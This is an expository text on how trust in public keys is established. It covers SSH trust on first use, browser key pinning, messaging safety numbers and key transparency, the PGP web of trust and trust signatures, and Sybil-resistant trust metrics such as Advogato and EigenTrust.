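SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Each server has its own key pair, called the host key. When Alice first connects, her SSH program receives the server's public key and shows her its fingerprint, a short hash of the key, with a warning that the server's authenticity can't be established. If she chooses to continue, the program saves the server's name and public key in a file on her computer.

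Like a bank's website, the server must also prove that it has the private key, so an impostor gains nothing by copying the public one. On later connections there are three possible outcomes, as Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, explain:

- The file has the same key for this server, and the connection goes ahead.
- The file has no entry for this server, and Alice gets the first-contact question.
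- The file has a different key for this server. The program prints a large warning and breaks off the connection.

The program warns that someone could be eavesdropping or that the server's key may simply have changed, but it cannot determine which.

Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, compared the client's stored list of host keys with certificates from a CA. The list needs no central organisation but can become hard to maintain. With a CA, the client stores only one key but relies heavily on the CA. They allowed programs to skip the key check at first contact because no widely used key infrastructure existed and the older login tools were far less secure. They meant this as a transitional measure, but it is still how most people use SSH.

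Trust on first use assumes that no attacker controls the network at first contact. A CA chain avoids that assumption but depends on every accepted authority being sound at every connection. The DigiNotar intruder could not have fooled Alice's SSH program, because no company's signature changes the keys in her file.

Suppose an attacker controls the network on one connection in 10,000, at random, and Alice connects to a server 1,000 times. If her program checked nothing, the chance of at least one interception would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. With a stored key, the attacker goes unnoticed only by intercepting the first connection, a 0.01 per cent chance. In nearly all cases of interception, Alice sees the warning, which protects her only if she heeds it.

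An attacker who intercepts a client's first connection to a server must also intercept every later one to avoid detection. The first time the client reaches the genuine server, the server's key will not match the attacker's key that the client stored, and the client will warn the user.

### Whether anyone checks

In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) set out to test whether people notice fingerprints that closely resemble the right one, which attackers can produce by generating keys until one comes close enough. He approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users and, to get a baseline, asked their support staff how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall a single case or find a record of one. He dropped the experiment, since near-matches could not lower a baseline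 of zero.

This evidence comes from memories and records, not from observing users. Some may have asked a colleague or given up on connecting. But the absence of any recorded enquiry from thousands of users over several years suggests that very few people check through official channels.

Attackers can also avoid the large warning. Gutmann describes a tool that intercepts a connection and offers an older or newer version of the protocol, which uses a different key. The victim's program has no key stored for that version, so it shows the milder first-contact prompt.

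Software could do the checking instead, because a server's owner can publish its fingerprints in DNS for SSH programs to look up. The most common SSH program does this only if the user turns the feature on. Neef and Wisiol scanned about 515 million domain names and found such records for roughly one in 10,000, more than half of them without DNSSEC signatures. Hennig, Neef and Mayer, in *Fix it*, wrote to 518 owners of domains whose records were wrong or unprotected, and 27 per cent fixed them. This method also means relying on a third party again, the domain's registry.

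### GitHub replaces its key

On 24 March 2023 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, replaced one of its SSH host keys. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) explains that the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository, probably by accident. GitHub had no reason to believe anyone had misused the key. Everyone whose SSH program had stored the old key saw the full warning.

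Mitchell (2023), in *github changed ssh key?*, asked fellow Perl developers about the change seven hours later. He could remove the warning by deleting a line from his file of remembered keys, but he could not tell whether GitHub had changed its key or somebody was intercepting his connection. The fingerprint in his warning matched the one GitHub had published, so the change was genuine. But GitHub had published it on a website, which Mitchell's browser would authenticate through a CA. Once the remembered key no longer matched, the only convenient evidence came from the CA system, which SSH had been designed to do without.

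GitHub also offered a command that deleted the old key and used curl to download the new ones. eMudhra's guessable keys later endangered users of curl and other tools.

The warning was also misleading about where the danger lay. A thief with the leaked key could have impersonated GitHub to anyone who still had the old key stored, and their programs would have connected without a warning, even though they rejected the real GitHub. A stored key has no equivalent of revocation, so each user has to learn of the theft some other way.

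Legitimate key changes are common enough to teach people to dismiss the warning. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), a discussion among users of laboratory control software, one participant reports more than 100 emails about automated jobs that failed because GitHub changed its key. The University of Tennessee's *Public Linux Environment* (2020) gave users commands for deleting the stored keys after a server was moved. In *SSH host key rotation*, Kadel-Garcia (2024) says many people turn off the list of stored keys entirely because networks reassign addresses between machines.

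### The keys built into Chrome

Chrome avoided the problem of first contact for Google's sites by including the expected keys in the browser. *Public key pinning*, a May 2011 post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, announced this for Chrome 13. For most Google sites, the browser would accept only a chain that contained a listed key. At first the list covered Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own CA. Chrome let user-installed roots override this check because companies and antivirus programs use such roots to inspect traffic.

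Chrome 13 came out in early August, just as the interception of Iranian users began. DigiNotar's false certificate passed all the usual checks, but its chain contained none of the listed keys. Palmer (2011), a member of Chrome's security team, adds in the message *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* that the browser did not let users click past the error. The attacker could therefore block a Chrome user's access to Google but could not read the traffic.

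Palmer wrote that pinning "uncovered this whole mess". Pinning did uncover the interception, but DigiNotar already knew of the breach. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the Iranian user's forum post led other people to report similar errors. Germany's computer emergency team then told its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. Chrome protected its own users immediately, but everyone else had to wait until someone asked about the error in public.

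Google could easily pin keys for its own sites because it ran both the sites and the browser, so it knew which CAs the sites used. Other sites had to ask Google to add them to the browser's list. By 2017, few had been added besides Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and the Tor Project.

### Why websites stopped pinning their own keys

The draft standard *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2014) let any site declare its own pins in a header, an instruction sent with a web page. The header listed the hashes of acceptable keys and how long to remember them. Until that time ran out, the browser rejected any chain for the site that contained none of those keys. The list had to include a spare key that the site was not yet using. Browsers learned the pins by visiting the site, so this was again trust on first use, with an added CA check.

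If a bank pins its keys for a year and then loses them all, including the backup, a customer who visited the day before cannot reach its site for another 364 days. The bank cannot send a correction because the customer's browser refuses to connect. Palmer reported that Langley called the feature a "foot cannon" for this reason.

Sites that pinned a CA's key so that they could replace their own freely could not know which chain each visitor's browser would build. GoDaddy, a large CA, had its root cross-signed by Valicert for older software. A site that pinned Valicert's key would have failed in newer browsers, whose chains stopped at GoDaddy's own root.

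An attacker who obtained a false certificate and intercepted a site's visitors for an hour could have sent them pins for the attacker's own keys. Those visitors' browsers would then have rejected the genuine site long after the interception ended, even if the site had never used pinning.

Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed dropping these headers from Chrome. He knew of no case of hostile pinning, confirmed or rumoured, but the benefit was small. An August 2016 survey had found the headers on only 375 of the million most visited sites. In the discussion of the proposal, Phillip Hallam-Baker explained that few sites had adopted them because, for most, being unable to publish is much worse than losing confidentiality.

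Chrome stopped supporting the key-pinning headers in January 2019. That November, Keeler (2019) announced in *intent to unship* that Firefox would do the same. Safari and Microsoft's Edge had never supported them. Chrome kept its built-in list for the time being, and one participant in the discussion, Rick Byers, was uneasy that Google's sites would keep a protection that others were losing.

Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency as the replacement. Several participants objected that the logs reveal a false certificate but do not block it, and that nobody would monitor them for a small site. The registry hijacks of September 2026 support the first objection, since a pin on Google's own CA would have blocked the false certificates at once in any browser that had stored it. But the hijackers could also have set their own pins on sites that had none, locking visitors out long after the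 registry had recovered. The removal was probably right for most sites, because few would have set pins and all would have been exposed to hostile ones.

### Safety numbers

End-to-end encrypted messaging apps face the same problem with people instead of servers. Alice's phone gets Bob's public key from the messaging company's directory. A dishonest company, or an intruder who controls the directory, can send Alice its own key instead, read her messages, and re-encrypt them with Bob's real key before passing them on.

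Apps such as Signal therefore remember Bob's key and tell Alice if it changes. To check the first key, Alice and Bob can compare safety numbers, which in Signal have 60 digits, half calculated from Alice's key and half from Bob's. Both phones show the same number unless the directory has substituted a key. Alice and Bob can read the digits aloud or, when they meet, scan a code from each other's screens.

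People are not very good at this comparison. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) measured how often participants in a laboratory accepted codes that did not match and rejected codes that did. Both errors were common for most methods, and people did worse when they were far apart than side by side. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) tested numeric codes of different lengths on 162 people. Participants missed more of the differences that matter for security when the codes were longer, even though longer codes should be harder to imitate.

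Those participants at least tried, because a researcher had asked them to. In ordinary use, Bob's key changes whenever he reinstalls the app or replaces a phone without transferring his data, so almost every notice Alice sees has an innocent explanation, much like the SSH warning.

### Key transparency

Alice cannot know whether Bob has bought a new phone, but Bob's phone can. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues built on this in CONIKS, a system they proposed in 2015, and later designs follow the same outline:

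1. The messaging company puts every account and its current keys into a Merkle tree, the structure behind Certificate Transparency logs. It signs the top hash at regular intervals, and each signed version includes a hash of the one before.
2. When Alice's phone asks for Bob's key, the company sends it with a proof that the key is in the tree.
3. Bob's phone regularly looks up Bob's own entry and raises an alarm if it finds a key that Bob's devices did not create.
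4. Phones or outside auditors compare the top hashes they have received, so that the company cannot show Alice one tree and Bob another.

CONIKS also hid the names in the tree, because a public list of everyone's accounts would have been a gift to spammers.

WhatsApp announced its version of key transparency in April 2023. Its users can verify a contact's key from that contact's encryption screen instead of comparing digits, and Cloudflare audits updates to WhatsApp's key directory. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, extended the system to Messenger in November 2025. Apple added a similar check to iMessage in December 2023, but only for people who turn it on, and Proton offers one for encrypted email. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is developing a common design.

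Comparing the top hashes remains the weak point, as it does for certificate logs. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using the network of who knows whom to make it harder for a company to keep two trees, and *DKVE* (2026) proposes a decentralised way to validate keys. Even with honest auditors, Bob is alerted only after the false entry exists, and Alice may already have sent messages to the wrong key.

### When the old key vouches for the new one

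A server can change its key without triggering a warning if it first uses the old key to introduce the new one. In recent versions of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, a server that has proved its identity with a key Alice's program already knows can announce its other keys. Her program stores them, so it still recognizes the server after the old key is retired.

Using the old key to authenticate a new one works for planned changes. It would not have been safe for GitHub in 2023, because whoever had the leaked key could have announced new keys too. The method is safe only while the owner alone controls the old key, and the most urgent reason to replace a key is that someone else may have a copy.

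An unbroken history of seeing the same key also doesn't show that the first connection reached the right server. If Alice first connected to a server that a thief had set up, her program will accept it for years, and will warn her if an honest administrator takes it over and changes the key. Key transparency has a similar limit. It can show that everyone sees the same key for an account called Bob, but not that the account belongs to the Bob she knows. To establish that, Alice has to meet him or rely on somebody who has.

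## The PGP web of trust: a valid key versus a reliable introducer

PGP, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, lets Alice rely on people who have met Bob to confirm his key. Users sign one another's keys to form a network of signatures called the web of trust, and nobody has to accept a central authority.

### Two questions about every key

In *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, Zimmermann distinguishes key validity, which is whether a key belongs to the person it names, from whether that person can be relied on to certify other people's keys. PGP calculates validity from signatures, but only the user can judge a person's reliability, and that judgment is usually called owner trust. An introducer is someone whose signatures on other people's keys the user accepts as evidence.

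A signature on a key certifies only who owns the key. Zimmermann remarks that signing a sociopath's key does not harm the signer's credibility, provided the key really belongs to the sociopath. Owner trust should reflect competence as well as honesty, so an honest friend who signs keys without checking them deserves little of it.

PGP also keeps owner trust private. When a user copies a key for somebody else, PGP leaves out the user's opinion of the key's owner, because Zimmermann regarded such opinions as confidential. Nobody else can therefore build on Alice's opinion of Bob as an introducer, and Alice depends only on introducers she has named herself. This largely meets Christianson and Harbison's objection to systems in which other people add to Alice's trust assumptions. Zimmermann's own reasoning was simpler. He trusted a friend not to lie, and the gullible friend trusted the President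 not to lie, but that gave Zimmermann no reason to trust the President.

He also set a higher standard for signing a key than for using one. Signatures from trusted introducers are enough to use a key, but a signer should have firsthand knowledge, preferably by getting the key directly from its owner. Otherwise, if Bob checks a stranger's key and three friends sign it because he did, Alice sees four signatures that rest on one check.

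### GnuPG's rule on a small network

GnuPG is a free program that follows the same design. GnuPG's *The GNU Privacy Handbook* lists four levels of owner trust. "Unknown" is the starting point, "none" is for people known to sign badly, "marginal" is for people who check keys properly, and "full" is for people whose signature is as good as one's own. Under the classic rule, a key is valid for Alice if it meets two conditions:

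1. Alice signed it herself, or one fully trusted introducer signed it, or three marginally trusted introducers did.
2. The path of signatures from the key back to Alice's own key is at most five steps long.

An introducer's signature counts only if the introducer's own key is valid. Users can change how many signatures are needed, and Zimmermann's guide describes an earlier setting in which two signatures from marginally trusted introducers counted as much as one from a fully trusted introducer.

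Suppose Alice has six keys besides her own.

| Key's owner | Who signed the key | Alice's owner trust | Valid for Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Alice | full | yes |
| Clara | Alice | marginal | yes |
| Dev | Alice | marginal | yes |
| Erin | Ben | marginal | yes |
| Farid | Clara, Dev, Erin | unknown | yes |
| Grace | Farid | unknown | no |

Farid's key is valid because three marginally trusted introducers signed it, so Alice can safely send him an encrypted message. His signature on Grace's key does not count toward its validity, because Alice has not judged how carefully he checks keys. Grace is only three steps from Alice, through Clara and Farid, so path length is not the obstacle. If Alice gives Farid full owner trust, Grace's key becomes valid, even though the evidence for Farid's own key has not changed.

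Now suppose Alice lowers Ben to marginal instead. Ben's key stays valid because she signed it herself, but Erin's key now has only one marginal signature, which is not enough. Erin's signatures stop counting, even though Alice's trust in Erin has not changed. Farid's key is left with only two marginal signatures, so it is no longer valid either.

The three-signature rule is a threshold scheme, and like other threshold schemes it is vulnerable to failures with a common cause. If Clara, Dev and Erin all checked Farid's passport at the same conference, one good forgery could fool all three. Such failures are quite likely because PGP users often hold key-signing parties, where attendees check one another's documents in turn.

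### Maurer's levels of trust

PGP has no way for Clara to tell Alice that Farid is a careful signer. In 1996 Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, proposed a logic that includes such recommendations. It uses four kinds of statement:

- Aut(X): Alice believes that her copy of X's key is authentic.
- Trust(X, i): Alice trusts X at level i. At level 1 she relies on X to certify keys, at level 2 to recommend people who certify keys, and so on.
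- Cert(X, Y): X has signed Y's key.
- Rec(X, Y, i): X recommends Y at level i.

Alice starts with the statements she believes or has received, and derives others by two rules:

1. Aut(X), Trust(X, 1) and Cert(X, Y) together give Aut(Y).
2. Aut(X), Trust(X, i + 1) and Rec(X, Y, i) together give Trust(Y, i).

The first rule extends key validity, and the second extends trust in introducers, lowering it by one level at each step. If Alice trusted Clara at level 2 and Clara recommended Farid at level 1, the second rule would give Trust(Farid, 1), and the first rule would then make Grace's key authentic. Without recommendations, as in PGP, only the first rule applies, and Alice can authenticate a key only if she herself trusts every person in the chain. Maurer thought trust fades so quickly along a path of recommendations that a reasonable system would use only a few levels.

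Both rules require Aut(X), which prevents circular reasoning. Suppose Alice has Ivo's genuine key but no opinion of him, and trusts Hana at level 2 without having her key. She receives a certificate for Hana's key from Ivo, and a recommendation of Ivo that appears to come from Hana. Alice can't use the recommendation to trust Ivo's certificate, because she needs that certificate to authenticate the key that signed the recommendation. Ivo could have invented a key for Hana and used it to recommend himself.

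Maurer then attaches probabilities to Alice's starting statements. Her confidence in a conclusion is the probability that she can derive it, which accounts for overlap between chains. Suppose two people, Y and Z, have both signed Bob's key, and Alice has their keys only through X. She gives X a 0.9 probability of being trustworthy and Y and Z 0.8 each, all independent, and is certain of everything else. Each chain alone gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both chains fail if X is untrustworthy, so their combined probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.86. Treating them as independent would wrongly give 1 − 0.28² ≈ 0.92.

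The model can also represent people who might fail together for other reasons, such as two colleagues in one organisation, but Alice would have to specify the connection. In the most general case, she would have to assign a probability to every combination of starting statements, which is more than a million numbers for twenty statements.

### Trust signatures

Maurer noted that PGP left out recommendations partly because they can be sensitive. Later versions added them as an option, and the current standard, *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), includes them as trust signatures. The Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* explains their use in large organisations, where staff change too often for everyone to assign owner trust to everyone else. An employee can delegate that judgment to the security office, for example.

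A trust signature adds two numbers, a depth and an amount, to an ordinary signature on a key. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) defines how Sequoia, a newer OpenPGP program, interprets them. The depth corresponds to Maurer's levels. At depth 0 the signer vouches only for the key, at depth 1 the signer also makes the key's owner an introducer, and at depth 2 the owner may appoint other introducers. The amount expresses how convinced the signer is, with 120 for fully and 60 for partially. The signer can also restrict an introducer to certain email domains, much as a name constraint restricts a CA.

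In Walfield's example, Alice signs Bob's key with depth 2. Bob signs Carol's key, Carol signs Dave's and Dave signs Ed's, all with depth 2. Bob may appoint only depth-1 introducers, so for Alice, Carol's depth shrinks to 1 and Dave's to 0. Alice accepts Dave's key as authentic, but his signature on Ed's key has no effect for her. Trust attenuates here as it does under path length limits in web certificates, except that Alice sets the limit for herself.

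The amount along a path is the smallest amount on any link, and amounts from separate paths add up. Sequoia calculates the total as a maximum flow, as if each link were a pipe with a limited capacity. If Alice gives Hana and Ivo 60 each as introducers and both fully vouch for Jo's key, the paths carry 60 + 60 = 120, so the key is fully authenticated. If Alice instead gives 60 to Ben, at depth 2, and Ben appoints Hana and Ivo, both paths run through the link from Alice to Ben. That link can carry only 60 in total, so Jo's key is only partially authenticated, however many people Ben appoints.

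Walfield deliberately does not treat trust amounts as probabilities, because people reason poorly about probability and an attacker lies when it is useful rather than making random mistakes, like Laplace's witness with a bet on number 79. The calculation still assumes that evidence from separate paths is independent, so it corrects for paths that share an introducer but not for introducers who were fooled by the same forged passport.

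### Measuring the web

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, analysed a copy of the public keyservers' database from December 2009. Keyservers store public keys and their signatures for anyone to download. The database held about 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 of them were still valid and had signed, or received a signature from, another key. The largest strongly connected set, in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other, had about 45,000 keys. That was 14 per cent of the 325,410 keys and less than 2 per cent of the whole database.

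Chains were often too long to use. The average distance between two keys in the large set was 6.07 steps, and GnuPG accepts at most five. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within that limit, but three quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500. These figures are upper bounds, because owner trust is private and a chain works only if the user trusts the introducers along it. Many keys also had only one or two signatures, too few for three marginal introducers to vouch for them.

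The large set did not depend on a few hubs. Two studies of data from 2001 had described the web of trust as a network held together by a few very well-connected members. But when Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys, 40,000 keys remained connected, and it took the removal of about 5,000 to halve the set. Three organisations, including the German publisher Heise, had run certificate authorities for PGP keys. Removing all three left 42,455 keys connected.

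Ulrich and colleagues concluded that the web probably worked well among people who were close to one another in it and signed keys often. A PGP user is at risk only from the introducers they chose but cannot authenticate most strangers' keys, which is roughly the reverse of a browser user's position.

### Too hard to use, and easy to flood

Most people never got as far as choosing introducers. *The GNU Privacy Handbook* summarises a study of PGP 5.0 by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, who asked twelve people to send a secret to their team by encrypted email. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret unencrypted, although half of the twelve had a technical background. The study was small and tested one program, but the handbook also blames the trust model itself, which it calls obtuse because users must fit every degree of trust into a few levels and then understand how many marginal signatures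 make a key valid.

Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* points out that a signature does not show how thoroughly the signer checked the key owner's identity, so Alice has to know the signer well enough to guess.

The public keyservers then became dangerous. They copied new material to one another, merged it with what they already had and never deleted anything. Ulrich and colleagues had counted this as a strength because an attacker would struggle to make a key disappear. But anyone could also sign someone else's key and upload the signature without the owner's consent.

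In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of two prominent contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. In *SKS Keyserver network attack*, Hansen warned that importing either key would very likely break a vulnerable installation in ways that were hard to diagnose. By 30 June he knew of a third affected key, according to a message quoted in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019). In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor recalled that somebody had earlier attached about 5,000 signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, and that tools for doing this had been available for years, but he thought the scale of the new attack was unprecedented.

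The junk signatures did not make any false key valid, because nobody had given their signers owner trust. Private owner trust protected users from deception but did not keep their software working. Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates that chain to a known root, but the keyservers had no condition for accepting signatures.

anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers with GnuPG and to adopt the Web Key Directory, which lets a program fetch a person's key from the website of their email domain. The program authenticates that website through a CA, so this replaces introducers with the system that PGP users had wanted to avoid. In July 2019 GnuPG's developers changed the program's default settings so that it discards other people's signatures on keys it gets from keyservers. The validity rule is still in the software, and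 signatures that arrive in other ways still count. But most users had collected their signatures from keyservers, so for them the web of trust effectively ended.

### Where people still sign keys

In December 2025 Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". One reply suggested the keyring of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux whose developers still hold key-signing parties. Funk (2025), in *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, applies the three-signature rule almost literally. Its package manager gives marginal trust to a few main signing keys, each held by a different person, and accepts a packager's key only if at least three of them have signed it.

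Unlike the wider public, these communities have few members, who meet at conferences and have a shared reason to check keys. Newcomers also have an organisation that decides whose signatures matter, so users do not have to judge hundreds of strangers. The result is closer to a small CA system with several signers than to the network of private opinions that Zimmermann designed.

Linux kernel developers adopted key signing after intruders broke into their main server in 2011, and the kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* still explains how to use their web of trust. Dissatisfaction with it grew after the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a fictitious developer, most likely a state actor, spent two years gaining maintainer status before adding malicious code.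 In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database.

Affinidi, which is working on the replacement, says face-to-face key signing is difficult to scale and painful to maintain, though it has an interest in saying so. On 7 October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery presented a privacy-preserving alternative at a conference of kernel developers in Prague (*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, 2026). They also cited the problem of North Korean agents who take programming jobs under false identities.

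A proof of personhood would make fictitious developers harder to create, but, much like PGP's check that a key belongs to the person it names, it would not establish that a contributor means well. Somebody real wrote the code that won the XZ attacker a maintainer's position. A state could also send an agent with convincing documents to a key-signing party, or have the agent build up real relationships.

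### Vouching for contributors

Vouch, a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, tries to address PGP's second question directly. Open-source projects had been receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated contributions because submitting code no longer took much effort. According to Willison's *Vouch* (2026), people can contribute only if someone has vouched for them, and a project can denounce someone to block them. Existing contributors do both through comments or a command-line tool, and each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

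Vouch has no equivalent of key validity. It lists accounts on GitHub or another code-hosting site and relies on the site to establish who controls each one. The list is an ordinary file that a project can share, whereas PGP kept opinions about whom to trust confidential. Sharing the list spares newcomers from earning trust again in every project, but people may hesitate to denounce a colleague in public, and an unfair denunciation can spread to other projects.

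It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that projects can combine their lists, so that one can check whether another already trusts a contributor. A project that does this loses the protection Alice had when she named every introducer herself. It accepts whoever the other project adds later and inherits standards it did not set. Someone who earned a place on the list by correcting spelling in the documentation could then submit code to a project that has never seen their programming.

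## Fake identities and the algorithms that compute trust: Advogato and EigenTrust

Vouch relies on GitHub to establish who controls an account, but one person can control fifty accounts. If a project lets one of those accounts vouch for others, that account can vouch for the remaining forty-nine. Creating many identities to gain influence meant for many separate people is called a Sybil attack. It threatens any rule that counts supporters, such as PGP's three-signature rule. PGP users limit the danger by choosing their introducers by hand, but algorithms that compute trust among thousands of strangers need another defence.

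### Why strangers cannot prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always present several, except under conditions that no large system can meet. Suppose Alice's computer stores copies of a file on several strangers' machines, so that no single dishonest stranger can destroy them all. It sees only identities, such as public keys, and one machine can generate as many of those as it likes. Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Such tests have several weaknesses:

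- Machines differ in power. The weakest honest machine must be able to pass, so an attacker with 50 times its resources can pass as 50 machines.
- Alice must test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker passes as one identity, then uses the same resources to pass as the next, without limit.
- Alice could also accept anyone for whom, say, three accepted identities vouch. But an attacker who has three accepted identities can then vouch for any number of others.
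- Honest machines that test newcomers at different times can be fooled even by a weak attacker. With 900 honest machines, the attacker divides them into 300 groups of three and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Three machines vouch for each identity, so Alice accepts all 300.

Douceur's model favours defenders, because every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. Even so, preventing fake identities requires participants to have nearly equal resources, all identities to be tested simultaneously across the system, and each newcomer to have more vouchers than there are dishonest machines.

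Douceur's argument concerns strangers who know each other only through messages, so people who have met are in a better position. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. Some systems rely on an authority without naming one. Those that identify machines by internet address, for example, depend on the organisations that hand out addresses.

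### How many keys an attacker must corrupt

A trust metric is a formula that calculates from a set of certificates whether to accept a key or an account. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) worked out the best protection any such formula could give, assuming that users want to accept most genuine keys and that d people have certified each key.

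An attacker can defeat any trust metric that depends only on the shape of the certificate network. The attacker chooses a widely accepted key with d certifiers, steals the certifiers' private keys, blocks their genuine certificates for that key and signs d new ones for a false key. The new network has the same shape as the old one, so the metric must accept the false key.

Tricking people is usually easier than stealing their keys, but it achieves less because the victims wrongly accept somebody as an introducer and do not sign the false key. The attacker therefore has to invent d false introducers and get d genuine people to certify each one, which could mean fooling d² people. The number is smaller if the same people certify several introducers, so Levien and Aiken multiply d² by a factor α, generally between 0.5 and 1. With ten certifiers per key (d = 10) and α = 0.5, a forgery requires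 10 stolen keys or 50 fooled people.

Levien and Aiken designed a metric that nearly reaches these limits, but it helps only if keys have many certifiers. In the PGP data they cited, about 35 per cent of the keys in the main connected set had only one certifier. A user could either reject all of those keys or risk accepting a forgery from anyone who stole a single certifier's key.

Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, traced a more serious problem to judging each key separately. An attacker who has corrupted enough people to get one fake accepted can use the same people to get a thousand more accepted. Levien instead judged all the accounts together, so that they compete for a limited supply of trust.

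### How Advogato limits the number of fakes

Levien tried this on Advogato, a discussion site for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site ran its metric once for each level. The calculation had four steps:

1. The operators chose a seed, an account they trusted in advance.
2. Each account received a capacity that depended on its distance from the seed, counted in certificates. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, gives the capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 at one or two steps and 50 at three, with smaller values further out.
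3. Units of trust flowed from the seed along the certificates. An account that received any units kept one and could pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
4. A program found the maximum flow, meaning the arrangement in which the most accounts kept a unit. The site accepted those accounts.

Suppose Alice is the seed and has certified Ben and Clara. Ben has certified Dev and Erin. Clara has certified Farid and, by mistake, Mallory, who has created 1,000 fake accounts and certified them all. Alice has a capacity of 9. Accounts one step from her have a capacity of 4 each, those two steps away have 2, and those three steps away have 1.

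| Account | Capacity | Units received | Units kept | Units passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (seed) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clara | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev, Erin, Farid | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Mallory | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 fakes | 1 each | 1 in total | 1 in total | 0 |

The site accepts all six honest members, Mallory and one fake. A simpler rule that accepted everyone within three steps of Alice would have let in all 1,000 fakes.

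The guarantee covers any number of fakes. Levien calls honest members who have certified a bad account "confused". The number of bad accounts accepted is at most the sum of (c − 1) over all confused members, where c is each member's capacity. This is because every unit that a bad account keeps comes from the seed and must pass through a certificate from a confused member, who can pass on at most c − 1 units. In the example, Clara is the only confused member, so at most three bad accounts are accepted, however many Mallory creates.

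This is useful only if people with high capacity are correspondingly hard to fool. Ruderman saw little reason to believe that someone four steps from the seed was four times harder to trick than someone five steps away.

Ruderman also found that an attacker can raise people's capacities. Suppose an attacker fools one person with a capacity of 400 and 400 people with a capacity of 1. The limit should be 399. But the attacker can use the account that the first person certified to certify the other 400. This brings them closer to the seed and raises their capacities to 25, so the limit becomes 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

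A reader of Ruderman's blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, objected that an attacker might be able to get people to certify bad accounts without being able to choose which ones. Ruderman replied that the attack works anyway, because the extra certificates come from the attacker's own account.

The real damage would probably be much smaller than the ceiling of 9,999, because the units must come from the seed, and the high-capacity person can pass on only 399 of them. Any others must reach the 400 through people who had certified them before the attack. Still, the flaw shows that the limit depends on capacities after the attack, which the site's operators cannot know in advance.

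### Advogato in use

After about 18 months, Advogato had more than 1,000 active accounts and, according to Levien, very little spam or trolling. Levien called this strong anecdotal evidence that the metric worked, but a small site for programmers may also have attracted few determined attackers. The seed was written into the software, and Levien saw little demand from users to choose their own.

The metric could not correct a mistake that many honest members made together. Somebody registered the name "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified this account as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site, and the metric rated it a Master too. One member was fairly sure that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway because Stallman deserved the recognition. These members were judging Stallman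 and had not checked who controlled the account, which is the question PGP calls key validity.

Certificates on Advogato were public, which Ruderman thought discouraged careless certificates but also pressured members to certify their friends at too high a level. The site also used them to decide whose diaries to show each reader, which encouraged people to certify entertaining writers whether or not they were good programmers.

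Levien had originally wanted a better way to certify public keys. In a comment on MeatballWiki, a website about online communities, Levien wrote that none of the trust metrics proposed for that purpose worked very well.

### EigenTrust's calculation

In file-sharing networks, people download from strangers' computers, called peers, and some peers send fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving each peer a single score based on all peers' experience with it. The method resembles PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

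For each pair of peers, s_ij is the number of satisfactory downloads that peer i has had from peer j, minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust then calculates

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0).

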